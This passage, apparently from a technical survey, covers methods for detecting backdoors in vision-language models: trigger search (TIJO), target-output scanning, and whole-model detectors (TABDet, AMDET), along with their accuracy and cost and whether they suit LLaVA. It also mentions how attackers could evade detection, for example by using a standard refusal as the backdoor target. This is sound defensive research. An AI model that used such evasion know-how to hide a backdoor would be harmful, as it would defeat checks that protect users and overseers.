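3. Move $u$ a step in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. Replace the token with the one in the vocabulary whose embedding $e$ gives the lowest value of $(e - e_s)\cdot g$, which estimates the change in loss from the swap.
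5. Repeat for 15 steps, then move on to the next answer.

The fourth step handles the discreteness of text by ranking the entire vocabulary with one gradient calculation, so the search doesn't have to run the model on every word.

For each model, Sur and colleagues kept the lowest loss over all answers. They then used a small statistical classifier, trained on models known to be clean or backdoored, to predict from that loss whether the model had a backdoor. The next table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

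| Planted trigger | Text search only | Image search only | Joint search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Plain patch | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Optimized patch | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Word and plain patch | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Word and optimized patch | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| All dual-key models | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.92 |

Searching for only the image half or only the text half of a trigger fails on dual-key models because the right word without the patch leaves the answer unchanged. Neural Cleanse, adapted to these models, scored 0.50 on the dual-key set and 0.59 on plain patches, while TABOR, a refinement of it, scored 0.98 on plain patches. The paper's headline improvement, from 0.6 to 0.92, is measured against a detector that examines the final layer's weights and doesn't search for triggers.

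The method had an AUC of 0.92, but even with the best threshold it classified only 85.6% of the models in the dual-key set correctly, so it was wrong about roughly one in seven. Some clean models had a loss near zero, as if they contained a backdoor. Sur and colleagues call these "natural trojans" and found them mostly in a few of the ten designs.

The search in feature space may add to these false alarms, because it can reach vectors that no picture would produce. Sur and colleagues tried to turn the recovered vectors back into patches. In models with only an image trigger, the vectors activated the backdoor 91% to 100% of the time, but the patches almost never did. Either the reconstruction method is weak or the detector rarely outputs vectors like these. They also found that joint triggers could switch the answers of clean models. When the classifier used the recovered trigger's success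 rate instead of the loss, its AUC on the dual-key set fell from 0.92 to 0.53.

The text trigger was easier to recover. The search found the exact word in 95% of the models with only a text trigger and in 75.6% of the dual-key models. Many of the misses were close, such as "ladders" for "ladder".

The search needs only the second network's weights and a few clean examples. The classifier also requires a collection of models known to be clean or backdoored, and Sur and colleagues used 320 for the dual-key set. The search is quick, as TIJO needs 15 steps for each answer. DBS, a method for text triggers, needs 80 to 100 steps, each taking about the same amount of computation.

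The joint search may matter less for instruction-tuned models, because the text half of a combined trigger usually works alone and a text search could find it. It would matter most when attackers have trained the model to answer normally when only one half is present, as *BackdoorVLM* did with its negative examples.

### Searching for the target output

A checker can also look for the attacker's sentence instead of the trigger. Once the model has started a memorized sentence, it completes it almost automatically, possibly even without the trigger. If no clean training example begins the same way, the model has not been trained to continue differently when the trigger is missing.

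The scan then needs no image or text pattern. The checker gives the model a clean picture and question, forces the first token $v$ of the answer, and lets the model write the next $k$ tokens. The score is the average log-probability of what it writes:

$$C(v) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=2}^{k+1}\ln p(y_t \mid v, y_2, \dots, y_{t-1}, I, x)$$

If each token of a memorized sentence has a probability of 99%, the sentence scores about −0.01. Ordinary writing, whose tokens average nearer 60%, scores about −0.5. Generating 20 tokens for each of the 32,000 possible first tokens produces 640,000 tokens, which takes about 11 minutes per clean input at 1,000 tokens a second. The search needs only the token probabilities and control over how the answer begins, not gradients.

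These numbers are illustrative, and the argument is an inference from the training loss. It also covers only some of the five kinds of target output that *BackdoorVLM* defines. A fixed refusal in unusual words should stand out, and so should appended text if the checker forces the token after a complete answer instead of at the beginning. A swapped concept or an answer about another image has no fixed wording to recover. The banana caption wouldn't stand out either, because thousands of clean captions begin with "The image shows a" and continue in other ways.

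Text that the model memorized legitimately, such as famous quotations and licence notices, would cause false alarms. A backdoor would be harder to detect if the attacker used the model's standard refusal as the target output, because that wording would not look unusual.

### Detectors that judge the whole model

Some detectors classify a model as backdoored or clean without reconstructing a particular trigger or target. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* describes two for text models. One, AttenTD, looks for attention shifting towards trigger words, but an attacker who controls the training can manipulate this signal.

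TABDet, the other detector, uses the model's output probabilities. It inserts a large set of candidate trigger words into clean inputs and records the log-probability of the correct label each time. If a candidate is close enough to the real trigger, a backdoored model gives the correct label an abnormally low value. Clean and backdoored models differ in the lowest 0.01% of the values, or 10 out of 100,000. TABDet summarizes the values in a form that is consistent across tasks, and a small network trained on clean and backdoored models uses this summary to classify the model.

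This avoids looping over the attacker's possible targets, but it needs a correct label whose probability can fall, and a caption has many correct versions. A checker could use the probability of a reference caption instead, but that would also fall for harmless reasons, such as a candidate word changing the meaning of the question. The method also has no obvious equivalent for image triggers, because there is no dictionary of possible patterns to try.

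The most recent detector for models that combine images and text is AMDET, from *Assimilation Matters* (2025), which examines the text encoder of models like CLIP. The paper reports that in a backdoored text encoder, the representations of all the tokens in a triggered sentence become very similar, an effect it calls feature assimilation. In a clean sentence such as "a photo of a dog", "photo" and "dog" would probably keep more distinct representations.

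AMDET uses gradients to search for token embeddings that produce backdoor behaviour. Embeddings are lists of numbers, so the search can adjust them gradually without having to find real words. AMDET requires no knowledge of the trigger, the target, the pre-training data or any classifier built on the encoder.

AMDET also found features in clean models that behave like backdoors, as Sur and colleagues did. It tries to distinguish these from planted backdoors by examining the loss landscape, or how the loss changes around the solution its search found, instead of only setting a threshold. Of these methods, it addresses false alarms most directly.

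AMDET doesn't transfer easily to instruction-tuned models. It scans CLIP's text encoder, which LLaVA and similar models discard, keeping only the image encoder. The attention collapse that Rong and colleagues measured in LLaVA's language model doesn't establish whether token representations also become alike there, because it concerns where attention goes rather than how similar the representations are.

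### From the tested models to LLaVA

All these methods were developed for models that differ from LLaVA in some important way:

| Method | Tested on | Triggers | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Image classifiers | Patches and a watermark | Weights, labeled pictures |
| DECREE | Vision encoders, including CLIP | Fixed patterns such as patches | Encoder weights, unlabelled pictures |
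| TIJO | Question answering from a fixed list | Words, patches and both together | Weights, a few clean examples, models of known status |
| TABDet | Text models on three tasks | Words | Output probabilities, candidate words, models of known status |
| AMDET | Text encoders of CLIP-style models | Text | Text encoder weights |

None of these tests covers a complete instruction-tuned model that writes its own answers. Liu and Zhang ran DECREE on an encoder that they then used in LLaVA, but the scan did not cover the language model.

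TIJO is the closest fit and could be adapted to LLaVA. The search could add its vector to the 576 image vectors that the connector sends to the language model, and treat each possible first token as an answer. At 15 gradient steps for each of 32,000 tokens, the scan would need 480,000 steps, which would take about five and a half days at one second per step on a 7-billion-parameter model. Stopping unpromising searches early, as Wang and colleagues did, might bring it under two days.

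At VLOOD's speed, making 100 backdoored copies of BLIP-2 to train the classifier would take about 40 hours on one graphics card. But a classifier trained on VLOOD's small patches might not recognize a different attack. Sur and colleagues had to train a separate classifier for each kind of trigger, and even among their dual-key models, an optimized patch was harder to detect than a plain one.
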